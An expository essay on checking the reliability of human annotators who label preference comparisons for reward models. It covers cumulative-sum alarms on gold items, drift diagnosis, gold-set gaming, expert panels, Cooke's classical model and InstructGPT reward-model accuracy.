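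Error: ln(0.35 / 0.20) = +0.560

Correct answer: ln(0.65 / 0.80) = −0.208

The sum starts at zero and never goes below it, so a year of good answers doesn't delay the detection of a bad week. An alarm sounds when the sum reaches 3. If an annotator gets one item right, two wrong, one right and one wrong, the sum stays at 0, then moves to 0.56, 1.12, 0.91 and 1.47. Starting from zero, six errors in a row set off the alarm, and a longer run of mixed answers can too.

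At 65% accuracy, the sum rises by an average of 0.35 × 0.560 − 0.65 × 0.208, or about 0.061 per item. At 80%, it would fall by about 0.054 per item if it could go below zero. For an alarm level h, the standard approximations are:

Gold items needed to detect the decline ≈ (h + e^(−h) − 1) / 0.061

Gold items between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.054

| Alarm level | Gold items needed to detect a fall to 65% | Gold items between false alarms |
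| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 19 | 81 |
| 3 | 34 | about 300 |
| 4 | 50 | about 900 |

These formulas ignore overshoot, the amount by which the sum usually jumps past the alarm level. With overshoot included, the figures for an alarm level of 3 are closer to 39 and 430.

If one item in ten is gold, an annotator who has labeled 34 gold items has produced 340 labels in total. About 306 of those are real comparisons, and the fall in accuracy adds about 46 errors to them before the check detects it. A developer who works in batches can hold back these labels until the check is complete.

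False alarms are common in a large team. If 40 annotators each answer 10 gold items a week, an alarm level of 3 produces about one false alarm a week. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer review, such as having a researcher relabel some of the annotator's recent work, rather than to automatic dismissal.

The test also depends on a realistic starting accuracy. If the test assumes 80%, an annotator whose accuracy has always been 75% would set off the alarm about every 105 gold items. This mismatch is especially likely if the developer takes the 80% from screening scores, which tend to be too high for the people who passed. A real fall from 80% to 75% would also take about 105 gold items, or 1,050 labels, to detect.

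### Finding out what has changed

A lower agreement rate doesn't always mean that an annotator has got worse. The whole group may have changed, the researchers may have changed their standard, or the model may be producing outputs that are harder to compare. A developer can distinguish these by keeping some old gold items with their original labels, having researchers label fresh items from live work, and occasionally asking researchers to judge the old items again without seeing their earlier answers:

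| What has changed | Annotators' scores on old gold items | Annotators' scores on fresh items | Researchers' new answers to old items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One annotator | One person's score falls | One person's score falls | About the same |
| The whole group | Most scores fall | Most scores fall | About the same |
| The researchers' standard | Steady | Most scores fall | Shift in one direction |
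| The outputs | Steady | Most scores may fall | About the same |

The cumulative sum test is best at finding changes in one annotator. Stiennon and colleagues used a simple check for changes in the whole group, which needed no gold labels. They worried that new hires and growing experience might gradually change the annotators' criteria. In most batches, they included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained to imitate them, and tracked how often annotators preferred the human-written ones. That rate stayed roughly constant, apart from noise.

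This is reassuring, but the check can miss a lot. With 200 such comparisons in each batch, the difference between two batches has a standard error of about 5 points, so a real shift of 5 points would be hard to tell from chance. The check is also poor at detecting carelessness when the normal rate is close to 50%. If annotators usually choose the model's summary 45% of the time, clicking at random would raise the rate only to 50%.

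Researchers will change some answers on a second reading even if their standard is the same. The direction of the changes helps distinguish noise from drift. Suppose researchers rejudge 100 randomly chosen old comparisons and reverse 25 answers. If their standard hasn't changed, switches from the longer output to the shorter one should be about as common as switches the other way. If 20 of the 25 go from longer to shorter, the researchers have probably come to favor length less, because chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

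Sometimes the researchers change their standard and teach the new one to the annotators. Agreement on fresh items then stays high, but scores on old gold items fall because the annotators are following the new instructions. A developer who doesn't update the old labels could dismiss the annotators who learned fastest.

Changes in the outputs can affect both how difficult the items are and how annotators judge them. In an early version of the 2019 project, annotators rated each output from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues found that these ratings tended to drift during training as annotators adjusted to the changing model's outputs. A 7 late in the project might therefore have meant something different from a 7 at the start. Comparisons avoid this problem because annotators judge both outputs at the same time, although they may still change how much weight they give to accuracy or length.

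### Annotators who recognize gold items

Hidden gold items are expensive to make, so developers reuse them, which makes them recognizable. If two annotators have each answered 100 items from a gold set of 200, they have 50 in common on average. If every ordinary comparison goes to only one person, any comparison that both have seen must be a gold item, so they could identify gold items by talking about their work. Shared-pool items, like those in the 2020 project, have the same weakness, and the annotators on that project discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room.

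Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) that groups of workers can exploit the small size of gold sets. They built a system that shared information between workers and flagged questions that were probably gold, then tested it with data from a crowdsourcing platform. Surprisingly, workers who used it spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work improved.

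Recognition can still be a problem. Volunteers in an experiment may behave better than people who set out to avoid work. If workers take extra care over gold items, their scores on those items overstate the quality of their other work. An annotator who gets 90% of the gold items right but only 65% of everything else would rarely set off the alarm described above.

Developers can make gold items harder to recognize by replacing them regularly and by sending some ordinary comparisons to several people, so a repeated item isn't necessarily gold. Relabeling finished work avoids the problem altogether.

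Some gold items are more useful when annotators know about them. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested standard quality-control methods on a task in which workers drew boxes around objects in images. The only method that improved the work was including visible gold questions and regularly telling workers how accurate they were. But an annotator who has seen the answer to an item can remember it, so the developer can't use that item as a hidden check on the same person later. A developer who wants to give feedback and also run hidden checks needs a separate set of gold items for each.

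### Gold sets that reward the wrong answers

If most gold items have the same kind of answer, annotators can pass without judging anything. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this risk with ratings from 1 to 10. When most scores were 7 or 8, workers could pass the filter with a simple strategy, such as always giving one of those scores.

Comparisons can have a similar flaw. If the longer output is the right answer to 80% of the gold items, someone who always chooses the longer one will score 80%, the acceptable level in the example above. Worse, honest annotators who get feedback on their scores may learn this rule without noticing. Shuffling the outputs between left and right doesn't help, because the longer output is easy to recognize on either side. The developer can balance the set so that the longer output is right half the time, and report separate scores for the two halves. An annotator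 who scores 95% on one half and 30% on the other is probably following a rule about length.

When testing programs have new raters score old essays, they can use equal numbers of essays at each score or keep the proportions of the original test. Equal numbers make it easier to see how raters treat rare scores, while the original proportions better reflect their everyday accuracy. A preference project could use balanced gold items to look for annotators' habits and random live items to estimate overall agreement.

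Wrong gold labels do the most harm to careful annotators. On a mislabeled comparison, an annotator who is right 95% of the time will match the label only 5% of the time, while someone who guesses will match it half the time. In the cumulative sum test, each wrong label usually adds 0.56 to a careful annotator's sum instead of subtracting 0.21. Since everyone sees the same gold items, one mistake can affect the whole team. Developers can find likely mistakes by looking for gold items that their best annotators miss more often than the others do. A researcher who didn't write the labels can then check them.

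### Annotators who answer with a language model

An annotator can also paste both outputs into a chatbot and copy its choice. Hidden gold items are a weak defense against this, because a language model can match people's combined judgment better than an individual does. One model did so with the persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026). If a developer had used the majority's choices there as gold labels, an annotator who copied the model would probably have outscored a typical honest one.

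Two annotators who agree much more often than their colleagues do may both be copying from language models, which agreed with one another more often than people did in *TaP* (2025). But a team of 20 contains 190 pairs, so if each pair judges 100 shared items and has a true agreement rate of 80%, about one pair will reach 90% by luck.

Gold items that language models tend to get wrong are a more direct check. The developer runs several models on the gold set, picks items where the models agree with one another but not with the researchers, and has someone confirm that the researchers are right. Suppose honest annotators miss 30% of these items and someone who copies a model misses 90%. Flagging anyone who misses at least 14 of 20 items would then catch nearly everyone who copies and only about one honest annotator in 4,000. Real results would be less clear, because an annotator may use a different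 model or copy only some of the time, and some honest people make the same mistakes as models. The developer would also have to find new items as models improve.

Language models can help annotators. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiment (2025), the reward model did best when annotators could use both search engines and language models. An annotator who asks a chatbot to explain a piece of code and then checks the answer may judge better than one who guesses. But if annotators copy the chatbot's verdicts, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences while the developer believes it is collecting human judgments.

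## Calibrating experts who know more than the researchers

Screening tests, training and hidden gold items all depend on researchers knowing which output is better, and they often don't know when the question is about drug doses or contract law. If a physician and a machine-learning researcher disagree about a medical answer, the researcher is more likely to be wrong, so researchers who test annotators against their own gold labels may reject the better judge. Developers who hire specialists therefore need another standard, such as a panel of experts, peer review or questions whose answers anyone can look up.

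Suppose a physician picks the better of two medical answers 90% of the time, the researcher who wrote the gold labels picks it 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. When they disagree, the physician is right in 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%, of cases. A weaker physician, who is right 70% of the time, agrees with the researcher 54% of the time. The two physicians differ by 20 points in accuracy but only 4 points in agreement, and chance alone can shift a score on a 50-item test by about 7 points.

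### What researchers can still check

Researchers without medical or legal knowledge can still see whether an expert followed the instructions, gave reasons and put in some effort. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI checked for these things in a test of AI models on professional work in 44 occupations. Experts wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other experts compared the models' work with a professional's.

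Task writers needed at least four years' experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and those accepted averaged 14 years' experience. These credentials, like good writing in Anthropic's early project, are useful only if they correlate with good judgment, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how well the credentials predicted it.

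The project split the review of tasks similarly. A generalist first checked that a task met the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation then judged whether the task represented the real work and whether a colleague could do it with the information provided.

Researchers had evidence of how much effort experts put into grading. Software recorded how long each expert took, which averaged 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a task, and experts wrote detailed justifications for their choices. A researcher could reasonably question a grader who finished in five minutes, but experts' reasons are harder to check. If an accountant prefers one spreadsheet because its totals are correct, a researcher can add up the columns, but the researcher may be unable to tell a good reason from a confident mistake when the preference depends on how the spreadsheet treats a tax credit.

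Researchers' judgment also influenced who became a reviewer. At first, the researchers read every task and promoted the experts whose tasks were consistently good. The most skilled reviewers then found, mentored and promoted others, while the researchers continued to spot-check approved tasks. If the researchers had mistaken polished documents for good professional work, the reviewers they promoted could have passed on the same mistake.

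### Panels of experts as the standard

The most direct substitute for a researcher gold label is the judgment of several experts. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests health advice against written criteria, such as when to refer someone to emergency care. Physicians judged whether responses met such criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Most cases had two judges, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

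In 77% of all judgments, the physician said the response met the criterion. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so the physicians' actual agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.37. HealthBench uses macro-F1 instead, which gives the rarer answer as much weight as the common one. On this measure, random answers would score 0.50, and the physicians' agreement is about 0.68.

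*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found almost the same figure, 0.681, in a sample of 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher, at 0.707, when compared with physicians. The project was checking the health information in Google's AI Overviews. Its coders had no clinical training, so it had GPT-4.1 apply HealthBench's criteria, which was better than having the coders guess. But the model's small lead could come from consistency alone, as in the simulation by Richie, Grover and Tsui.

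A few bad judges do not seem to explain the physicians' poor agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in answers. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Leaving out the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points.

The 2.4% measures only differences in leniency, so these results don't show that all the physicians judged equally well. A physician who answered at random but said "met" 77% of the time would look normal. Finding such a physician would still require gold items or a comparison with colleagues.

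The analysis is more useful for improving the questions. When a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for prompts without uncertainty. If physicians disagreed on 20% of the clear prompts, they would disagree on about 39% of the unclear ones. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer might therefore get more agreement by adding a patient's age or current medication to the prompt than by replacing physicians, although unclear prompts explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

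GDPval's grading is closer to preference annotation, because experts compared two or more pieces of work without labels showing who had made them. For each comparison between a model and a professional, an expert's score H is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Opposite choices count as 0 agreement, and a tie against a clear choice counts as half. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on average, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Both figures were higher for weaker models, partly because experts rarely preferred those models' work. GPT-4o, for example, won 12.5% of the time. If there were no ties, two experts who each picked GPT-4o's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time. A developer setting a cutoff from such figures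 should calculate chance agreement separately for each model.

Experts agree more on some kinds of question than on others. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared consultations by physicians and AI systems, with two actors each playing the patient in ten scenarios. Checklists written for each case gave more reproducible results than several of the broad ratings, such as how clearly the doctor explained things. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) used experts' agreement with each other on each component of empathy as the benchmark for crowdworkers and models. This is fairer than a single cutoff, because disagreeing with an expert is weak evidence of poor judgment on components where experts often disagree.

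A standard may also depend on which experts are on the panel. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared a group of 90 physicians, 80 of them still residents, with a more senior group of 45. Each group made 82,500 decisions about whether responses met written criteria. Agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven. Many of the worst disagreements involved plausible answers that omitted something important, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. A developer can look for similar disagreements by adding a second, smaller panel with different training.

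### Experts who correct one another's questions

Experts can also check the test items. In GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, experts validated one another's questions, and the writers revised them after objections. Each of GDPval's 1,320 tasks similarly went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions in between.

Revision is most useful when an objection exposes a flaw in the question. If a reviewer points out that the right dose depends on the patient's kidney function, adding that detail improves the question whichever answer the writer had in mind. But after revision the writer and reviewers are no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence, as it was for OpenAI's researchers after discussion.

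An expert who took no part in the first judgment provides a better check. Patwardhan and colleagues took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a professional and asked other experts how bad its work was. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. If the first expert's choice had been the gold label for these comparisons, almost a quarter of the later ratings would have been marked wrong.

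### Questions with answers that researchers can look up

Researchers can check the answers to some expert questions without a panel. They can often confirm that a court case exists, that code passes its tests or that a dose matches the official table. In medicine, published guidelines can settle many other questions.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) scored treatment plans by how well they followed evidence-based guidelines. It included separate tests for recommendations that had changed over time or differed between regions, so the correct answer could depend on the date and place. A gold label for a medical comparison should therefore record both.

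A language model scored the plans on a four-point scale. Its score matched the clinicians' on 89% of 200 plans and was within one point on 96%. These figures probably overstate its reliability, because the clinicians saw an earlier version's score before confirming or correcting it, which may have swayed them, and the team calibrated the model on the same 200 scenarios. Anyone who uses guidelines to test annotators should hide the expected answer until the annotators have chosen.

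Such items are good at catching experts who are careless or out of date, but they are less informative about judgment. A lawyer may spot every invented citation and still give poor advice on whether to settle a case.

### Cooke's classical model

A more formal way to use questions with known answers comes from risk analysis, where governments and companies often need estimates that no data can supply. The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the late 1980s, scores experts on "seed questions" from their field and gives more weight to those who score better. The analyst knows the answers to these questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.

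Experts give a range for each quantity by estimating its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from a World Health Organization project on foodborne diseases. One question asked for the average level of lead in Nigerian children's blood according to a United Nations report.

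The model scores two things. The first is statistical accuracy, which researchers used to call calibration. The three values divide the scale into four intervals, and if the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the shares actually observed over M seed questions s₁ to s₄. As Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, the distance between the two is:

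G = 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Intervals that contain no answers add nothing to the sum. The score, C, is the probability that an expert with perfect statistical accuracy would do at least this badly by luck. It is calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means that luck is a poor explanation for the expert's result.

The second score is informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. If rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that interval i covers, and the scale is an ordinary one such as 0% to 100%, the score for one question is:

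I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Someone who answers 5, 50 and 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 gets an information score, I, of zero, because a person who knew nothing could give the same answers. The analyst averages I over the questions and multiplies it by the expert's statistical accuracy, C, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score.

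Suppose that three physicians answer ten seed questions about percentages, and that each physician's answers are all about as informative as the typical one shown:

| | Typical answer | True values in each interval | C | I | C × I | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate ranges | 20, 40, 60 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 96% |
| Narrow ranges | 30, 40, 50 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |
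| Wide ranges | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 4% |

The second physician is the most informative, but six of the ten true values fell outside the stated ranges. With a cutoff of 0.05, that physician gets no weight. The third is accurate but uninformative. Suppose the panel has to estimate the chance that a treatment helps more than half of patients, and the three physicians' ranges imply 20%, 80% and 50%. Equal weights give an estimate of 50%, while performance weights give 0.96 × 20% + 0.04 × 50%, or about 21%.

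Experts' statistical accuracy scores (C) can differ by a factor of thousands, while their information scores (I) usually differ much less, so accuracy mostly determines the weights. Cooke intended this, because experts shouldn't be able to make up for being wrong by giving narrow ranges.

The scores seem to reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institute did significantly better than their students on technical questions, by both measures. But many experts score badly. Only 4 of the 72 experts (6%) in the World Health Organization's project had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, compared with 29% in other studies. Aspinall and colleagues attribute this to the project's constraints, such as questioning people remotely. The experts who gave narrower ranges also tended to be less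 accurate (rank correlation −0.40), so confidence is a bad reason to give an expert more weight.

### Whether weighted panels beat equal weights

If performance weights work, they should improve answers to questions that weren't used to set them. Performance-weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 44 of 45 studies from before 2006, but the comparison used the same seed questions that had determined the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* adds that the comparison used the method's own score, C × I, which may have favored it.

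Researchers rarely learn the true answers to the questions they hire experts to answer, so they test the experts' weights on seed questions, whose answers they already know, setting some aside for the test. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews the dispute over whether weighting experts by performance helps on these held-out questions. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the removed question. Performance-weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but not when they expanded the sample to 40.

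Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to weighted panels. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another thinks 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and the panel correctly gives tails a 50% chance. Removing one tail makes the first expert appear four times as credible as the second, so the panel gives the missing tail a chance of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%, or 32%. Removing one head likewise lowers the panel's chance of heads to 32%. Over ten tosses, the probability the panel gives the results comes out about 100 times too low.

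Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. In 26 of 33 studies conducted after 2006, weighted panels had a better combined score than equally weighted ones. If the methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The improvement came from narrower ranges, which made the weighted panels about twice as informative, although their statistical accuracy was about 75% of that of the equally weighted panels.

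This is good evidence that weights help when informative ranges are valuable, but weaker evidence that they make experts' answers right more often. Cooke invented the method, and the method's own score decided the winner. When there were ten seed questions, each test used only two of them. The best reply to these concerns is a study by Eggstaff and colleagues that also compared the panels' middle values with the truth. The weighted panel came closer in 74% of 75 million predictions, though many of these came from different splits of the same questions.

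The advantage doesn't hold in every study. In the San Diego study, the weighted panel did better on the questions that set the weights but worse on the held-back questions, however many questions the analysts used for each. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse. It also reports Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

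Hanea and Nane, who favor the method, show that small differences between experts' answers can produce misleading scores. In their example, two experts gave identical ranges on ten questions and differed only in four middle values. The expert whose four values were exactly right scored 0.39 for statistical accuracy, while the other scored 0.83. The method counts a true answer that equals the middle value as falling below it, so the exact guesses upset the expected balance of true answers above and below. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical workshop and advise against reading much into the difference between two scores that are both above 0.05.

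A preference project can't apply the method directly, because annotators choose between outputs instead of estimating quantities. A version for yes-or-no questions exists, but it has rarely been used and needs many more seed questions. Hanea and Nane also note that equal weights often do well for producing a best estimate rather than a range, which is closer to what a preference project needs. With only a few checkable comparisons, a developer would probably do better to remove the experts who clearly fail and weight the rest equally.

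### When the test questions are unlike the work

Seed questions are useful only if people who do well on them also do well on the real task. Hanea and Nane therefore want seed questions to match the field and format of the questions of interest. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities were related. A physician who knows the infection rate in every country may likewise be poor at choosing the more helpful reply to a worried parent.

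Even within one field, skill on one case may be a poor predictor of skill on the next. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the error variation came from the individual items. A screening test for physicians therefore needs many different cases rather than a few long ones.

Seed questions can also be too closely related. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that one shared anomaly can ruin a good expert's score. Suppose an expert's ranges contain nine of ten true values and the tenth value is above its range, for a statistical accuracy of about 0.68. If two more of the ten questions concern the same unusual year and their true values are also above the expert's ranges, the score falls to about 0.06, although the expert failed to foresee only one event. Gold comparisons that all depend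 on the same medical fact have the same problem.

### When experts share a school or a mistake

Experts may disagree because they belong to different schools of thought. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), three psychiatrists with similar training rated 360 chatbot responses using the same instructions. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want a clear standard. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of such studies, lists a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for the same project, which is less agreement than expected by chance.

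In interviews, each of the three psychiatrists described a coherent approach to treatment, and differences between these approaches, such as how directive a chatbot should be, led to different ratings. The psychiatrists could have invented these philosophies after the fact, and with only one psychiatrist for each approach, the study can't show whether an approach reflects a school of thought or a personal habit. But if this explanation is right, more training toward a common answer would hide a real choice about treatment, and an average of the three ratings might describe a response that none of them would recommend.

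A developer could test whether experts disagree because they belong to different schools of thought by recruiting several from each school. If psychiatrists who favor the same approach agree 80% of the time and those who favor different approaches agree 55% of the time, the disagreement between schools comes more from their approaches than from carelessness. The developer then has to decide which approach the model should follow, or when it should follow each.

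High agreement can be just as hard to interpret. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and treatments from physicians and AI models. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.75 to 0.94, equivalent to 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert. They agreed almost equally well about diagnoses in Western medicine (0.940) and in traditional Chinese medicine (0.931), so their agreement did not show which tradition's diagnoses were correct.

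A profession can also be wrong for a time. When a medical guideline changes, physicians who trained before the change may all prefer the old advice and outvote the one physician who has read the new guideline, as Ana and Ben outvoted Cara in the earlier example. Researchers could correct a gold label based on that majority by checking it against the new guideline or patient outcomes.

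## Reward model accuracy as a test of annotator calibration

Developers collect comparisons to train a reward model, so they can also judge annotators by the resulting model. The usual test is to train a reward model on some annotators' comparisons and measure how often it predicts the choices of held-out annotators. If it predicts those choices almost as well as the choices of the annotators it was trained on, the two groups probably share a standard. But a reward model can also score well by learning mistakes that all the annotators make.

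### Two experiments on InstructGPT

The best-known results come from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, in which Ouyang and colleagues ran two experiments with different people and different models. The two experiments are easy to confuse because the paper uses the term "held-out" in describing both.

The cross-validation experiment used only the project's training annotators, whom OpenAI had chosen with its screening test. The researchers split them into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group with three random seeds. The models predicted 72.4% ± 0.4 of the choices of annotators in their training set and 69.6% ± 0.9 of the choices of annotators in the held-out groups. Guessing would score 50%, so the models were 22.4 points above chance on the training annotators and 19.6 points above chance, or 88% as much, on the held-out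 ones. The drop of 2.8 points is almost three times its margin of error (√(0.9² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.0), so it is probably real.

The reward models had therefore learned more than individual quirks, but the experiment can't rule out that they learned habits shared across the team. There were about 40 annotators, so each group had roughly eight. A habit shared by a quarter of the annotators would appear in most groups, so a model could learn it from four groups and use it to predict the fifth group's preferences.

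An average can also hide annotators whom the model predicts badly. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, points out that a model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority group's preferences. If a model predicts 75% of choices correctly for nine out of ten annotators and 50%, which is chance, for the tenth, its average is still 72.5%. A developer could hold out one person at a time and report each score. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) did this in one experiment, but used eight existing reward models as raters instead of people.

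For the other InstructGPT experiment, the researchers hired separate annotators from the same vendors without screening them. These annotators supplied no training data but judged the outputs of the finished language models. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators, who chose the largest InstructGPT model over the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time. The paper gives no reward model accuracy for the unscreened group, so the 69.6% figure applies only to screened annotators.

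Similar win rates are weak evidence of similar judgment. Two groups could each prefer InstructGPT on 85% of prompts and still make opposite choices on as many as 30% of them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found less disagreement than that in MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the dataset identically. Jha calculates that changing annotators would alter the order of six such models about 28% of the time, and of ten models 86% of the time, because the gaps between ten models would be smaller.

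The unscreened annotators' verdict shows that InstructGPT's improvement was large enough for people outside the project to notice. But it shows little about how those annotators would have labeled two similar outputs, which is much of what annotators do when they produce training data.

### Why the unscreened annotators agreed more

Annotators evidently didn't need screening to agree with one another. Unscreened annotators agreed 77.3% ± 1.3 of the time, compared with 72.6% ± 1.5 for screened annotators. The 4.7-point gap is more than twice its margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

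The screening may still have been useful. OpenAI was mostly looking for people who could recognize harmful content, and it wanted a varied team, which may disagree more often for good reasons. The unscreened group may also have had easier comparisons, because they judged finished models that differed a lot in quality. Agreement in the summarization project depended heavily on how hard the comparisons were, so a modest difference in difficulty could account for the whole gap. Annotators who used a shortcut, such as choosing the longer output, would also agree more often.

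An experiment that gave both groups the same comparisons could separate these explanations. It would still need some way to tell which group's choices were better.

### How close 72.4% is to the ceiling

The agreement between annotators also limits how well a reward model can predict their choices. By the formula given earlier, if two annotators agree 72.6% of the time, an ideal predictor would match one annotator's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The reward models' accuracy of 72.4% is just below that range.

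If annotators chose at random on the disputed comparisons, the models had learned almost everything they could from their annotators, and more labels or a bigger model would barely help. If all comparisons were instead equally hard, an ideal predictor would score 84%, and the models had achieved only two-thirds of the possible gain over guessing.

Results from the summarization project support the higher ceiling. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8 points, so most of these models still had room to improve. But the tasks were different, and InstructGPT's annotators may have disagreed more about matters of taste.

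A reward model that predicts an annotator's choices as well as another annotator does may still have room to improve. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, trained only on Reddit summaries, matched annotators' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. At that rate of agreement, an ideal predictor could have scored anywhere from 67% to 79%.

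### Why removing weaker labels did not help

Stiennon and colleagues tried two ways of removing the least reliable labels from a reward model's training data, and neither improved the model. Removing those labels ought to help if a reward model reproduces its annotators' mistakes.

They first left out labels below each annotator's confidence threshold, above which labels should agree with researchers 80% of the time. A cautious annotator might reach that threshold with a mild preference, while an overconfident one might reach it only near the end of the scale. This filter made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out annotators who agreed with researchers less often didn't help either.

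Random errors explain most of this. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers output A to output B. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that developers usually treat each label as a random draw with this probability. If annotators then flip their answers by accident at a rate e, the probability of a label for A becomes:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 10% of labels are flipped, a probability of 80% falls to 74% and one of 60% falls to 58%. Flips pull every probability toward 50%, but none crosses it as long as the flip rate e is below 50%. A reward model with enough data will therefore give A and B scores that are closer together but still in the right order.

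Noisier labels do mean that the developer needs more of them. Flips shrink the distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the random variation between labels stays about the same for closely matched outputs. Halving the signal requires four times as many labels, so the information in each label is proportional to (1 − 2e)²:

| Annotator's accuracy | Information per label, (1 − 2e)² | Labels needed to match 100 from an 85% annotator |
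| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 0.49 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 196 |
| 65% | 0.09 | 544 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 4,900 |

A label from an annotator who is right 65% of the time is worth about a fifth of one from an annotator who is right 85% of the time. Both accuracy figures come from the summarization project, but they are based on comparisons that differed in difficulty. On the same comparisons, the gap between annotators was probably smaller, and the weaker annotators' labels were probably worth more than a fifth of the stronger ones'.

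Ordinary training gives every label equal weight, so a very weak label can do slight harm by diluting the better ones. Adding a few weaker labels helps only if 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, is more than half as large for them as for the other labels. If the other labels are 85% accurate, the weaker ones must be more than 67.5% accurate to help.

Suppose 800 labels come from annotators who are 85% accurate and 200 from annotators who are 65% accurate. Using only the better labels is like having 800 × 0.7² = 392 error-free ones, where 0.7 is 1 − 2e for an error rate e of 15%. Pooling all 1,000 labels, for which 1 − 2e averages 0.62, is like having 1,000 × 0.62² = 384. Weighting each label by its annotator's reliability is like having 392 + 18 = 410. If doubling the data adds 1.1 points of accuracy, the best and worst options differ by only about 0.1 points. A null result is therefore unsurprising,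 especially since the team had already dismissed its weakest annotators.

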